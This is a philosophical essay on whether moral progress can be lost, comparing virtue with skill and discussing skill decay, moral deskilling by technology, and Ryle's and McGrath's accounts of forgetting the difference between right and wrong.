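# Can Moral Progress Be Lost? Skills, Moral Functioning and the Lock-in of Values

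## What would it mean for moral progress to be lost?

Moral progress is a change for the better, by moral standards, in a person or a society. Philosophers disagree about whether it happens and whether it lasts. Moral gains seem to last in a way that trained abilities do not. A pianist who stops practising gets worse, but it sounds odd to say that a decent person has got out of practice at decency. If a kind woman turns cruel at sixty, her friends will look for a cause such as grief, illness or bad company, and are unlikely to blame a lack of practice. Whether this impression is right, and whether something similar is true of societies, depends on what counts as a moral gain and what counts as losing it.

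### Progress and regress

Moral regress is a change for the worse by the same standards. In *Moral progress*, a survey of recent work, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) treat progress and regress as largely the same kind of change in opposite directions. In the broadest usage they describe, a father makes moral progress when he learns to be more patient with his children, and so does a world in which murder rates fall. Some philosophers use the term more narrowly. Ruth Macklin (1977) applied it only to societies, their institutions and periods of their history, not to individuals. That seems too strict. A man who stops beating his children has changed for the better by any moral standard worth having, and we can ask whether the change will last even if we don't call it "progress".

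A more consequential dispute is about what has to improve. Broad progress is a better state of affairs, such as less violence or fewer early deaths, whatever brought it about. Narrow progress is an improvement in people's moral beliefs, motives and conduct. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, favour a narrow conception, on which only improvements that come about through human moral capacities count as moral progress. On this view, if a terrible tyrant dies of cancer, an example from Sauer and colleagues, the world is better but nobody has made moral progress. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), prefers the broad notion, partly because the criteria for progress and regress should match. Climate change comes largely from innocent acts like driving to work or owning a refrigerator, so anyone who counts only narrow progress will have trouble counting it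 as regress.

Both notions are useful, and progress in one sense can be lost without being lost in the other. An epidemic can wipe out a century's gain in life expectancy without making anyone less decent. But nobody supposes that life expectancy, once it has risen, stays high by itself. The puzzle about the pianist is whether narrow progress, meaning better beliefs, motives and conduct, has some tendency to last by itself.

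A society can get worse without losing any progress it had made, for example by inventing a new cruelty. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, suggests keeping "moral regress" for a relapse into a prior state and using "moral decline" for a slide into a new bad one. Ordinary usage is looser, and "regress" can reasonably cover both, but the distinction is worth keeping because a society can only lose progress it has already made. A brief setback need not be a loss either. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, point out that a progressive series of changes can include steps backward, as long as the final state is better than the initial one.

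### Four places where a gain can sit

Musschenga and Meynen also supply a way of saying where a gain is. They divide what they call the morality system into four components:

- beliefs, meaning the values, principles, rules and judgements that make up a moral code;
- the motives and emotions from which people act;
- conduct, which takes in habits as well as single actions;
- the institutions in which a group has deposited its morality.

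They assume that these four components depend on one another, so moral progress will change all of them. This is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't imply that the four change at the same speed or reverse together. Sauer gives an example that is hard to reconcile with the assumption. Millions of people now take animal rights seriously, which would have baffled most of their ancestors, while farms treat pigs, chickens and cows worse than ever and on a far larger scale.

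Slavery shows how a society could lose moral progress in one respect and keep it in another. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* acknowledges that the old slave trade is now illegal in every country, yet slavery survives, and some of its new forms are in certain respects worse than the old. A region might abolish slavery and stay free of it for generations, until some employers began to hold migrant labourers through debt and by taking away their passports. The law would still forbid slavery, and most residents, if asked, would still call it an abomination. The region would have kept its progress in institutions and beliefs but lost part of its progress in conduct. People who disagree about whether moral gains last could then both cite accurate facts about the region, one side using its laws and opinion polls and the other the treatment of its labourers.

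Albersmeier distinguishes dispositional progress (a better propensity to act well) from actual progress (better actions) and impactful progress (better practices that succeed in improving the world). A generous man who loses his money can no longer give any away. He has lost the impact and most of the actions, but his disposition may be unchanged. Similarly, a pianist with a broken wrist can't play, but that is different from being out of practice.

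It is hard to judge whether a society has lost moral progress overall. It may gain individual freedom and lose solidarity, and Musschenga and Meynen doubt that the two can always be weighed on a common scale. It is usually safer to ask whether a particular gain has been lost in a particular place.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that moral progress cannot be lost might be making any of three claims.

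- The conceptual claim: if a gain disappears, it was never moral progress.
- The psychological claim: people who have made moral progress do not lose it.
- The historical claim: societies that have made moral progress do not lose it.

The conceptual, psychological and historical claims need different kinds of support. The conceptual claim depends on the meaning of a word, so no survey or archive could confirm or refute it. Testing the psychological claim would require following people through their lives, and testing the historical claim would require examining what became of past reforms. Neither of these last two claims establishes the other. Every member of a generation might stay decent until death and the society still lose its decency, because the children learned something else. A law may also go on protecting people long after most citizens have forgotten why anyone wanted it. So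 even if the idea of forgetting how to be decent is odd, it does not follow that democracy or human rights are safe.

Saying that a moral gain "cannot" be lost could mean that it is durable or that it is irreversible. A gain is durable if it tends to last and takes unusual causes to undo, and irreversible if nothing can undo it. One clear relapse refutes a claim of irreversibility, but a claim of durability fails only if relapses are common or happen easily. Durability also comes in degrees. Sauer imagines that lab-grown meat ends factory farming, that people then grow less tolerant of animal suffering, and that this makes the gain "less reversible". This is a reasonable claim about durability, but it gives no reason to think that factory farming could never return.

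How much the difference matters depends on the time span. Suppose a gain has a one per cent risk of reversal each year, independent of other years. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90 per cent for a decade, 37 per cent for a century, and one in 23,000 for a thousand years. Anyone living through the decade would call such a gain durable, but it would almost certainly be reversed within a millennium. Real risks are not constant, and a gain may well become safer as it ages. Still, the example shows why the survival of a gain throughout someone's life is weak evidence that it will always last.

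### "If it was lost, it was never real"

The conceptual claim has some support, because the word "progress" implies some permanence. In *Moral progress*, Lumer (2025) holds that a single good deed that brings somebody short-term help is not yet moral progress, since progress must have "a certain longevity". Yet he adds that moral progress can be "quickly undone by independent developments in the opposite direction".

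Moral progress must be durable, but it can still be undone quickly. Lumer describes progress as an improvement "actually designed for longevity". He can hardly mean "designed" literally, because he also counts improvements that nobody designed, such as the end of the Little Ice Age and its crop failures. The best reading is that the improvement must be of a kind that would persist if nothing else intervened, whether or not it actually lasts. By this test, a law that gives tenants secure homes is progress even if a junta repeals it eighteen months later, while a landlord's gift of one month's rent is not. Schinkel and de Ruyter (2016), in *Individual moral development and moral progress*, likewise speak of "durable positive change", which a person could still lose.

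A defender of the conceptual claim has to go further and hold that the loss itself proves there was no progress. On this view, a woman who turned cruel at sixty was never really kind, and a country that brought back torture had never really given it up. This makes the thesis true by definition, but no case could then count against it, because its defender rejects every counterexample simply for being one. The thesis also offers no reassurance, because someone who accepts it and wants to know whether the abolition of slavery will last must now ask whether abolition was real progress, and can't find out until the end of history.

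The move also gets the comparison wrong. If things were bad at one time, better at a second, and as bad as ever at a third, the second state was still better than the first, because that comparison depends only on what those two states were like. For example, people who lived in freedom for forty years still had those years of freedom, whatever happened to their grandchildren.

The same reasoning would make skill as impossible to lose as virtue, since one could say that a pianist who can no longer play never truly could. No one says this, because people heard her play. For the contrast between the pianist and the decent person to mean anything, what they did before the lapse has to count in both cases as evidence of what they had.

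A lapse can, however, be evidence about what came before. If a clerk is honest while auditors visit and starts stealing the week they stop, it is fair to conclude that his motives had never improved. Buchanan and Powell allow for such cases by counting better compliance with valid moral norms, but not mere conformity, as progress. But the conclusion about the clerk depends on when he stole. Had he stayed honest through ten years without an audit and stolen only when debt was about to ruin him, the same theft would look like a failure of real honesty. Even in the first case, his conduct was better for a while, so something was lost there too.

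### By what standard?

Judging whether a change is moral progress or a loss of it requires a standard of better and worse. Musschenga and Meynen call this standard an evaluative base, which may be a shared moral tradition, an overlap between several traditions, or a theory such as that of human rights. They suggest that most Dutch people today would agree that the Netherlands has made moral progress since the sixteenth century, but it is doubtful that the Dutch of the sixteenth century would agree. People with different standards may therefore disagree about whether a change is a loss or a recovery. Sauer and colleagues list homosexuality and lending at interest among the things that people used to condemn but no longer do. If the old condemnation of either was a mistake, a country that outlawed it again would have lost progress, even though its legislators would no doubt describe the change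 as moral renewal.

According to Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi declines to identify positive instances of moral improvement in her book *Progress and Regression*, and instead understands progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain forms of regression. This standard judges procedure rather than results, but applying it still requires telling good learning from bad.

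Shifting standards can also make it look as if moral progress has been lost. Sauer reports experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people judged a series of 1,000 faces or acts. As threatening faces or unethical acts became rarer, people began to apply those labels more widely, and by the last 200 trials they were applying them to borderline cases they would earlier have let pass. Their judgments of clear cases hardly changed. A society whose standards rise faster than its conduct may therefore believe it is getting worse while it is still improving. Establishing a loss requires judging the earlier and later states by the same standard.

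Buchanan and Powell treat their own standard for moral progress as provisional. They argue that people have often been wrong about morality and that there is no reason to think the sources of error are gone. They say this applies even if some moral truths are independent of anyone's opinion, since the existence of such truths would not mean that people now know them all. Their example is the old norm against unmarried women having children. Dropping it looks like progress, but they allow that in an unjust society, where poor single mothers get little support, keeping it might have been better all things considered.

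They still think judgements about progress are more reliable when people have sound factual information, hear the points of view that prejudice would exclude, and live without extreme inequality. They cite a letter, preserved by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as a caring grandmother, then mentions with approval that the leader of a local tax protest had died on the wheel and that thirteen others had been hanged. If inequality can distort a kind person's perception this much, a society that becomes less equal may also become less able to recognise the change as a loss.

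Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time and nobody can revise it. If moral gains last on their own, people might have less reason to lock in their values, but mistaken values that last in the same way might also be harder to correct.

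## How does being moral differ from being able to play the piano?

If a person's moral gains last better than trained abilities, the explanation should lie in what the person has gained. According to Schinkel and de Ruyter, an individual makes moral progress when various components of moral functioning develop and become robustly integrated in the person's identity. Moral functioning is how someone's moral perception, judgement, motivation, emotion and conduct work together. Suppose a man who used to mock a colleague's stammer comes to notice the colleague's embarrassment, thinks the mockery cruel, feels ashamed of it and stops. These changes have become part of his identity once being considerate matters to his sense of who he is, so that he would also be considerate to a new colleague in a new job.

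Integration might make the gain last. If the man had learned only that his manager disapproved of mockery, his restraint would probably end when the manager left. But this explanation could be circular. Schinkel and de Ruyter already count only durable change as progress, and Bina (2023), in *Agency in Progress*, adds that a real improvement should hold across contexts. If "robust integration" just meant that a gain lasts, it couldn't explain why. It has to mean something that one could check beforehand, such as how much the man cares about being considerate, or how many areas of his life the change has reached.

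Schinkel and de Ruyter also deny that moral progress implies an end-state in which nothing is left to improve. The same is true of skill, since, as Musschenga and Meynen remark, an athlete can go on improving even if there is no such thing as a perfect performance. Moral character can also be stable without being rigid. Bina borrows John Dewey's phrase "habits of flexibility" for traits such as a readiness to revise one's beliefs, which can be as stable as any others. A woman can change her mind about euthanasia after nursing her father without losing her moral character, just as a pianist can change her mind about how to play Bach without losing her technique.

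### An argument for the asymmetry

With this account of moral progress, one can construct an argument that moral functioning should fade less readily than a skill.

1. A skill is optional. A pianist may give up the piano without doing anything wrong, but nobody may give up decency.
2. People exercise their moral functioning every day, so it never lies unused for long.
3. Moral functioning includes motivation. A decent person wants to go on being decent, whereas someone can be able to play without wanting to.
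4. Moral functioning shapes what a person notices, and so keeps supplying occasions for its own use.
5. Giving it up would mean becoming someone else, which people rarely do.

Therefore moral functioning is less likely than a skill to fade through lack of use. Even if this is true, grief, fear or bad company might still make a person morally worse.

### Optional skills and daily exercise

Playing the piano is optional, but many skills, such as walking, talking and counting, are necessary for nearly everyone. These skills last very well in people who keep using them. An obligation to remain decent also doesn't guarantee that people will. If being optional makes a skill less durable, that is presumably because people who are free to stop using it often do. So the premise that skills are optional adds little to the premise that people exercise their moral functioning daily.

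Daily exercise is a better reason to expect moral functioning to last. A person can easily go a year without playing the piano, but hardly anyone goes a year without a chance to lie. Still, this exercise is uneven, since an office worker gets daily practice in patience and honesty but perhaps none in refusing a shameful order from someone powerful. He could maintain the parts of his moral functioning he uses often while others go unused for decades. He could also practise the wrong thing, for example by shading the truth in every report he writes.

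This premise also lends considerable support to doubts about the asymmetry. If decency lasts because people use it every day, it lasts for the same reason that a working pianist's skill lasts. The phrase "out of practice at decency" would then sound odd only because hardly anyone gets the chance to stop practising, and a hermit who returned to town after twenty years might really be out of practice.

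### Motivation and willing error

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives a reason to think that the difference is not only one of opportunity. He compares art, including crafts, with practical wisdom, the capacity to reason truly about what is good or bad for human beings and to act accordingly. He says that a person who errs willingly is better than one who errs unwillingly in art, but worse in practical wisdom and the virtues.

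A piano teacher who plays a phrase with the wrong rhythm so that her pupil can hear the mistake does not damage her standing as a pianist. If anything, she shows how much control she has. But a man who humiliates a waiter on purpose can't defend himself by saying that he knows how to be polite, because knowing makes what he did worse. Aristotle connects this with a difference in aims, since making something has an end beyond itself, whereas good action is its own end.

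Some cases seem not to fit the distinction between skill and morality. If a surgeon deliberately botches an operation, his colleagues will call him a terrible doctor, although he is as skilled as ever. This is probably because "doctor" names a role with commitments as well as a set of skills, so calling someone a bad doctor can be a judgement of his motives. An honest woman who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding is not a counterexample either, since she acts deliberately but arguably makes no moral error.

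Aristotle's contrast shows that motive is part of virtue in a way that it is not part of skill. A person can therefore lose a virtue, but not a skill, just by losing the motive. A pianist who has come to hate music can still play tonight's concert, whereas a man who has stopped caring about other people has already lost his kindness, however well he remembers how kind people behave. Including motivation in moral functioning therefore makes it more durable only if the motivation is itself durable.

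Krettenauer and Stichter (2023), in *Moral Identity and the Acquisition of Virtue*, treat moral identity as the goal of being a moral person, which someone can hold for a lifetime. Unlike the goal of being a loving spouse or a good scientist, it isn't confined to a particular role, so it need not end with widowhood or retirement. They cite a meta-analysis which found that people with a stronger moral identity tend to behave more morally, though the effect is only average in size for social psychology.

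Krettenauer gives three reasons why the effect is not larger. People who mainly want to avoid being bad can protect their self-image by distancing themselves from the wrong they do. Others care more about appearing moral than about being moral. And people with a very concrete idea of morality may treat their past good deeds as credit that excuses present bad ones, so their confidence in being moral contributes to the lapse. Wanting to be a moral person therefore gives some protection against getting worse, but how much depends on what exactly the person wants.

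### What a person notices

Probably the best reason to expect moral functioning to maintain itself is that being moral helps people notice opportunities to act morally. On a crowded train, a considerate passenger sees that the woman by the door is about to faint and gives up his seat. A less considerate passenger might never have noticed her. Each kind act may also make the next opportunity easier to see. Pianists aren't kept in practice this way, because being able to play doesn't give them more opportunities to play.

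But the same loop can run in reverse. Someone who has begun to overlook other people's distress will think he meets fewer occasions for kindness. He will get less practice and have little to warn him that anything is wrong, whereas a pianist who has neglected her scales at least hears the wrong notes. Aristotle describes the extreme case. He says that pleasure and pain can destroy our judgement about what to do, though not our judgement that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Someone ruined in this way no longer sees the end he ought to act for.

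One might also doubt that moral judgement is settled enough to maintain itself. Liberti (2025), in *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, discusses a challenge from Michael Klenk and Hanno Sauer, who argue that people can't keep morally irrelevant features of a situation from influencing their moral judgements. Stress, the wording of a question and the language someone is thinking in all have such an influence. This is not itself evidence of regress, since a magistrate who judges more harshly when she is tired hasn't become a worse person. But it suggests that even a well-integrated moral outlook guides judgement less reliably than the argument for the asymmetry assumes.

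Liberti considers a reply based on the work of Quassim Cassam, who thinks lasting traits such as gullibility and prejudice often explain bad thinking better than passing circumstances do. His example is Oliver, who spends his spare time on conspiracy websites and believes the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. A smell in the room or a bad mood might affect Oliver's thinking, but it wouldn't explain this belief. Cassam holds that people can manage such traits, for instance by exposing themselves to examples that contradict a stereotype or by asking themselves sceptical questions. Liberti objects that moral progress would then look like a "highly fallible as well as exhausting process of cognitive management". She raises this as a problem for the idea that people could ever fully control their judgements, but it is also a problem for the asymmetry, because if staying fair-minded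 takes constant management, it needs upkeep much as playing the piano does.

### Becoming someone else

There is experimental evidence that people see morality as close to the core of who someone is. *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young, 2017) reports that participants thought changes to a person's memories or widely shared moral beliefs (such as those about murder) would alter the person's identity more than changes to preferences or controversial moral beliefs (such as those about abortion). This fits the thought that coming to approve of murder would change who a woman is far more than giving up the piano would.

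Many moral gains start out as controversial beliefs. Opposition to slavery was controversial in the eighteenth century, and the view that it is wrong to eat animals still is. If people see controversial beliefs as less central to identity than shared ones, then this premise gives us the least reason to think that new gains are secure.

The phrase "someone else" is also unclear. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* discusses Phineas, a man whose moral character changes after an accident. Many people feel that the man after the accident is no longer Phineas. Yet nobody would think a bank could plausibly refuse him money from Phineas's account on the ground that he wasn't Phineas. So he must seem to be a different person in some other sense, and the premise needs to specify which sense it relies on.

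The philosopher Kevin Tobia found that people are also readier to deny that someone is the same person when he has got worse than when he has improved. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary concept of identity, because if a kind man and a cruel man are two different people, they are different whichever came first. A contributor to the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* considers this asymmetry dangerous because popular ideas of identity seem to underlie many moral and legal decisions. Perhaps people say "he's not himself any more" partly to express disapproval, or hope that the better man will come back.

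Even setting these problems aside, the premise describes how serious the loss would be but does little to show that it is unlikely. A man can become very different without ever deciding to, through small steps that each leave him recognisably himself. He might fiddle an expense claim, then cover for a friend who has stolen something, then help with the next theft.

### How quickly do skills fade?

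The other half of the contrast, that skills fade without practice, has good support. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about trained skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap would do worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Physical tasks declined less than cognitive ones, so a pianist who stops practising might keep her finger technique better than her memory for the notes.

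Krampe and Ericsson (1996), in *Maintaining Excellence*, compared younger and older pianists, some of them experts and some accomplished amateurs. On general tests of mental speed, the older players in both groups showed the usual decline with age. On musical tasks, the older amateurs showed a similar decline, but the older experts were only slightly below the young experts. Older experts who had done more deliberate practice in later life, meaning effortful work aimed at improving rather than simply playing, had kept more of their ability. This supports the idea that pianists need to keep practising to maintain their skill, although the study looked at ageing rather than at people who had stopped playing. It also can't rule out that some people practised more because their playing had held up well.

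Other skills last well. Fleishman and Parker (1962), in *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill*, gave people long training on a tracking task that simulated intercepting a target by radar. After as much as two years without practice, the trainees had lost very little, and they regained it within the first few minutes of retraining. How much they kept depended most on how good they had become during the original training. So relearning can be far quicker than first learning, and a pianist with twenty years' experience may lose less skill, and recover it faster, than the average in the meta-analysis suggests.

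Choosing the piano therefore makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The contrast would be much less striking if we compared being decent with being able to ride a bicycle. Even a pianist doesn't lose everything at the same rate. After ten years away, she may stumble through a sonata she once played well, but still hear at once when someone else phrases it badly, and love it as much as ever. A fair comparison would match her ear and her love of music with a decent person's perception and concern, rather than her technique with that person's whole character.

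### Is virtue a skill?

Some philosophers see no contrast between being moral and being able to play the piano, because they think virtue is itself a skill. Krettenauer and Stichter trace the comparison back to the ancient Greeks and find a modern version in Julia Annas's work. A beginner at the piano or at honesty follows rules or copies a model, while an expert understands what she is doing and responds to the particular situation. The rule "Never tell a lie" is easy to learn but little help to someone whose dying father asks whether his estranged son has called. Krettenauer and Stichter suggest that, with enough experience, a virtuous person may see what to do much as a strong chess player sees a good move.

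They also answer Aristotle's point about aims by noting that not every skill aims at a separate product. A carpenter builds in order to have a house, but a dancer or musician produces nothing apart from the performance. They add Linda Zagzebski's observation that even if some skills are unlike virtues, this shows only that not every skill is a virtue, and virtues might still be skills. This is a good reply, and it fits the piano especially well, but it doesn't address willing error. A dancer who stumbles on purpose is still a fine dancer, even though her dancing has no product.

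If virtue is a skill, it may need upkeep. Krettenauer and Stichter argue that to get better at anything, people have to keep attempting what they can't yet do and look for feedback on their mistakes, since experience and repetition aren't enough. Their example is someone who tries hard to keep a promise but fails, feels guilty, apologises and makes amends, and then makes the same mistake again and again. He is motivated to act morally but not to improve. They propose that moral identity supplies the motivation to improve, though they admit that this is speculative and that most of the evidence for it is indirect.

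This argument is about getting better, so it doesn't show that people who stop trying to improve will get worse. Krettenauer and Stichter say that people who don't work on their mistakes remain at a fixed level of skill. A man who keeps breaking his promises may be no worse at sixty than at thirty. Showing that virtue fades without upkeep would require combining their account with the evidence on skill decay, which mostly concerns abilities that people have stopped using altogether. Ordinary life may not make people more virtuous, but it could give them enough practice to keep the virtue they have.

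The view that virtue involves skill does fit much ordinary speech. It sounds strange to say that someone is out of practice at decency, but not that she is out of practice at apologising, saying no to her boss or comforting the bereaved. These abilities are parts of moral functioning, and we naturally talk about them as we do about playing the piano.

### Handing moral work to machines

If moral functioning depends partly on skill, then people might lose some of it when something else does the work for them. Shannon Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, argues that information technology could erode moral skills, as automation eroded the skills of machinists. Her cases are automated weapons, new media and social robots. For example, a son who leaves a robot to feed and calm his confused mother gets less practice in patience than one who does it himself.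 Vallor does not think this loss is inevitable, and argues that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

*What Do We Have to Lose?* considers a related argument that moral technology might stifle moral progress by removing the struggle to do the right thing. The paper adopts Dale Jamieson's broad notion of moral progress, on which less struggle would be a loss only if it led to fewer right acts or a worse state of affairs. If moral progress is instead a development in the person, less struggle might be a loss even without those effects. Musschenga and Meynen report Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's example of a student whose papers get much better. If we learn that somebody else wrote them, we withdraw the claim that the student has made progress. A man whose phone composes all his apologies seems to be in a similar position, although Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that people can sometimes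 make moral progress without playing an active part in it.

Bina raises a similar doubt about nudges, which steer people towards better choices by changing how the options are presented. People may not go on choosing well once the nudge is gone. This differs from deskilling, which is the loss of an ability, because people who behave well only because of a nudge may never have acquired it.

There is some evidence that machines can cause deskilling outside ethics. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so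 something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, the doctors had become worse at noticing something that mattered to their patients, and we have no reason to think they cared about their patients any less.

So the study is suggestive for Vallor's hypothesis but doesn't test it. A test would have to measure a moral ability, such as recognising distress or dividing blame fairly, in people who had handed that work to a machine and then had to do it themselves. It would also have to check whether their concern for others had changed, since someone might become worse at helping while being just as willing to help.

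### Commitment and competence

A defender of the asymmetry can accept that virtue involves skill but reply that it also involves commitment. Suppose a hospice nurse returns to the ward after ten years in an office. She cares about the patients as much as she ever did, but she talks too much and misses the moment when a family wants to be alone. She is out of practice, and a few weeks on the ward will probably fix that. Another nurse, who never left, still knows exactly what to say but no longer cares whether anyone is comforted. More practice won't help her, and might only make her better at hiding her indifference.

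So the asymmetry holds for commitment, but not for the skills people use to act on it. Those skills can fade as piano skills do, presumably at a rate that depends on how well a person learned them and how often she uses them. A person whose goodwill is unchanged might therefore treat others worse than she used to.

Lack of practice plays a different role in commitment than in skill, even though both can seem to need exercise. A pianist who stops playing gets worse as a result. If a man says that he loves his brother but hasn't phoned him in ten years, although he easily could have, we begin to doubt that he does. His silence is a sign that he has stopped caring, and perhaps part of what not caring consists in. This better explains why "out of practice at decency" sounds odd, since a person who could act decently and has stopped doing so is already less decent.

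If this is right, we can learn from the oddness of the phrase what decency is, but not how often people lose it. Aristotle's remarks fit this reading. He says that a state which is only a matter of reasoning can be forgotten but that practical wisdom cannot, yet in the same chapter he says that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's judgement about what to do. So, on his view, people can lose practical wisdom, but not by forgetting it.

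## Can a person forget the difference between right and wrong?

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a modern counterpart to Aristotle's remark that nobody forgets practical wisdom. In *On forgetting the difference between right and wrong* (1958), he imagined someone who, when asked whether he knows the difference, replies that he learned it once but has forgotten it. Ryle thought this reply ridiculous and wondered why it is. People do forget important things they used to know. A widower may forget the date of his wedding, and a retired teacher may lose most of her Latin.

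Learning about right and wrong can sound odd too. Midgley (1996), in *Can education be moral*, recalled that many people found it strange when a British education secretary asked schools in 1994 to teach pupils right from wrong. They would not have found a lesson on the difference between wasp stings and bee stings strange. Cowan (2019) adds that a student can memorise the dates of the French kings, but it is hard to say what he would be doing if he sat down to memorise that capital punishment is wrong.

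Ryle's sentence "I have forgotten the difference between right and wrong" resembles "I am out of practice at decency". The second sounds odd because someone who could act decently and has stopped doing so is already less decent. It is harder to explain why Ryle's sentence sounds odd, because it is about knowledge, and people do forget things they know.

### Aristotle's two reasons

Aristotle touches on this question twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and gives a different reason each time. In Book I, chapter 10, while discussing whether happiness can survive bad luck, he says that nothing human is as stable as virtuous activity, which people think more lasting even than scientific knowledge. Happy people spend their lives in the best of these activities, more continuously than in anything else, and he says this seems to be why they don't forget them. In Book VI, chapter 5, he says that nobody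 forgets practical wisdom, and takes this as evidence that it is more than a state of reasoning.

The reason in Book I is about practice. It would also apply to a working pianist's skill or a man's knowledge of his way home, and it leaves open that someone who went long enough without acting virtuously might forget virtue. The reason in Book VI is about what practical wisdom consists of. On the usual reading, practical wisdom adds a desire for good ends to reasoning. If so, losing it would not merely be forgetting, however long it had gone unused. Ryle's solution is of the same kind as the one in Book VI.

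### Ryle's solution

Ryle thinks that the word "forget" does not apply to the difference between right and wrong at all. *Remembering what is right* (Doyle 2020) points out that Ryle first dismisses some easier explanations of why the man's reply is odd. One is that people are unlikely to forget the difference because they have plenty of opportunities to use what they know about it. But that would only make the reply surprising. If the man claimed to have forgotten his mother's name, we would worry about his health, but we would understand his claim. Treating virtue as a skill doesn't help either, because skills can be lost without practice.

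Ryle had once thought otherwise. According to *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* (Dougherty, 2020), he argued in 1940 that genuine moral knowledge is a skill, a matter of knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is so. If his earlier view was right, people should be able to get rusty at morality much as they do at the piano.

In his later account, Ryle finds it incongruous that someone should know the difference between good and bad poetry but care no more for one than the other, and he thinks the same of morality. A woman who knows that it would be wrong to read her daughter's diary has scruples about it, and is ashamed if she reads it anyway. This caring need not be any single feeling. Ryle's list includes shock, indignation, admiration and enthusiasm. So parents who teach a child the difference between right and wrong bring her to take certain things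 seriously, such as telling the truth, as well as giving her information, and Ryle calls the result "an inculcated caring".

His last step is to argue that "forget" is the wrong word for losing the knowledge of right and wrong. A man who forgets a date, or whose Latin gets rusty, thinks of this as "a diminution of my equipment" and not as a change in himself. But if he becomes less conscientious, he has changed. Since knowing right from wrong includes caring, losing that knowledge would mean ceasing to care, which is no more a kind of forgetting than falling out of love is.

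Ryle's argument has a gap. If moral knowledge consists of a belief and a concern, a person could lose it by losing either one. Losing the concern is not forgetting, but a person might keep the concern and forget the belief. To close the gap, Ryle would have to deny that moral knowledge has two separable parts, and he does seem to have denied it. In matters of taste, he writes, "the partitions are down" between knowing, wanting and feeling.

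*‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022) reads Ryle along these lines. On this reading, moral knowledge is a third kind of knowledge that can't be reduced to knowing facts, knowing how to do things, or both together. If a child has learned every moral rule by heart and has perfect manners, but cares about none of it, then on this view she hasn't learned even part of the difference between right and wrong.

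### McGrath's blind spot

Sarah McGrath agrees that Ryle's sentence is absurd but thinks it is possible to forget the difference between right and wrong. In *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, McGrath (2015) criticises Ryle's solution and several others before offering her own. Mancini (2017) describes her solution in *Intuition, Theory and Anti-theory in Ethics*, a review of the volume containing her essay. McGrath compares Ryle's sentence with a complaint that a congressman used to know the difference between right and wrong but has forgotten it. That complaint makes sense, so the absurdity must come from saying it about oneself. Someone who has forgotten the difference has a moral blind spot and can't recognise what he has lost, although other people can.

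This fits McGrath's wider view of moral knowledge. Phillips (2020), in a review of her later book *Moral Knowledge*, quotes her working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and that their efforts to preserve it can fail in all the same ways. People often forget ordinary knowledge, so it would be awkward for McGrath if they couldn't forget moral knowledge too. According to Wilkinson (2021), in another review of the book, she also thinks that someone whose moral judgement is getting worse will struggle to notice the decline.

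In McGrath's favour, the absurdity fades in the past tense. A recovering gambler might well say, "For most of my thirties I forgot the difference between right and wrong," now that he can see what he couldn't see then. But he probably means that he stopped caring whom he hurt, and the voter who complains about her congressman probably means something similar. We can check this by adding a reminder, which normally goes with forgetting. "He forgot that taking bribes is wrong, but his secretary reminded him" sounds absurd, while "He forgot that the dentist had moved, but his secretary reminded him" does not. The speaker in the bribery example is describing somebody else and has no blind spot himself, so the blind spot can explain only part of the absurdity.

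Mancini accepts McGrath's solution to the puzzle but thinks Ryle's main claim still holds, since forgetting the difference between right and wrong would involve ceasing to care about it. On this view, the two accounts are compatible because Ryle's is about what the loss would consist in and McGrath's is about who could notice it.

### Attitudes instead of beliefs

Adam Bugeja's solution, in "Forgetting your scruples" (2016), is more radical. *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* (2020) describes it as non-cognitivist. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is an attitude, closer to disapproval or desire, and not a belief about how things are. If they are right, people don't forget that torture is wrong because only information can be forgotten. Someone who says he forgot he disliked olives has forgotten a fact about himself, but he still has the dislike, as he finds when he eats one.

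It would be remarkable if the way the verb "forget" behaves could show that there are no moral beliefs. But *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* argues that Bugeja's account, even after some repairs, is no better than a similar explanation available to people who think moral judgements are beliefs. It also argues that both explanations face a counterexample.

Intentions move people to act, yet people often forget them. A man means to post a letter on his way to work and comes home with it still in his pocket. So a state can be practical and still be easy to forget. This is a problem for Ryle as well, unless moral concern differs in some further way from an intention to post a letter.

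The obvious explanation appeals to character. The man with the letter in his pocket is much the same man he was at breakfast, but he wouldn't be if he had lost his objection to torture during the day. *The Puzzle of Moral Memory* favours an explanation of this sort, based on the connection between character and the practical side of moral attitudes, but concludes that support for it should be conditional and tentative. The idea is close to Ryle's remark that someone who becomes less conscientious is a changed person.

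### Remembering that meat is murder

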